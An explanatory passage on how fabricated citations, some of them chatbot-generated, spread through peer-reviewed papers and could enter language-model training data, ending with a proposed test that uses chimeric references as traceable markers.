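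There is good evidence that fabricated references spread from one paper to others. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) quotes Topaz as saying that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references and that some appear in systematic reviews. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of references that match no real publication but already appear in other papers' bibliographies in Google Scholar. Most of these were more likely copied than invented separately, because invented titles seldom coincide.

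Some nonexistent references began as human mistakes rather than chatbot output. Tay traced one nonexistent education paper to citations in articles dated 2019 and 2021. A model trained on those articles could reproduce the false citation in answers to new authors.

No study has shown that a model learned a false reference from a published paper and then reproduced it. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a risk but did not test it. The "Neuralrgb-d" reference is inconclusive, as is the test in which Topaz and colleagues used passages published with fabricated references.

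İlter proposes using chimeric references as markers, because their unusual combinations of title and authors make copies easy to trace. Researchers could give the opening words of such a reference to models from before and after its first publication and ask them to complete it. If only the later models could complete it, and they failed on similar invented references that nobody had published, the false reference must have entered their training data.
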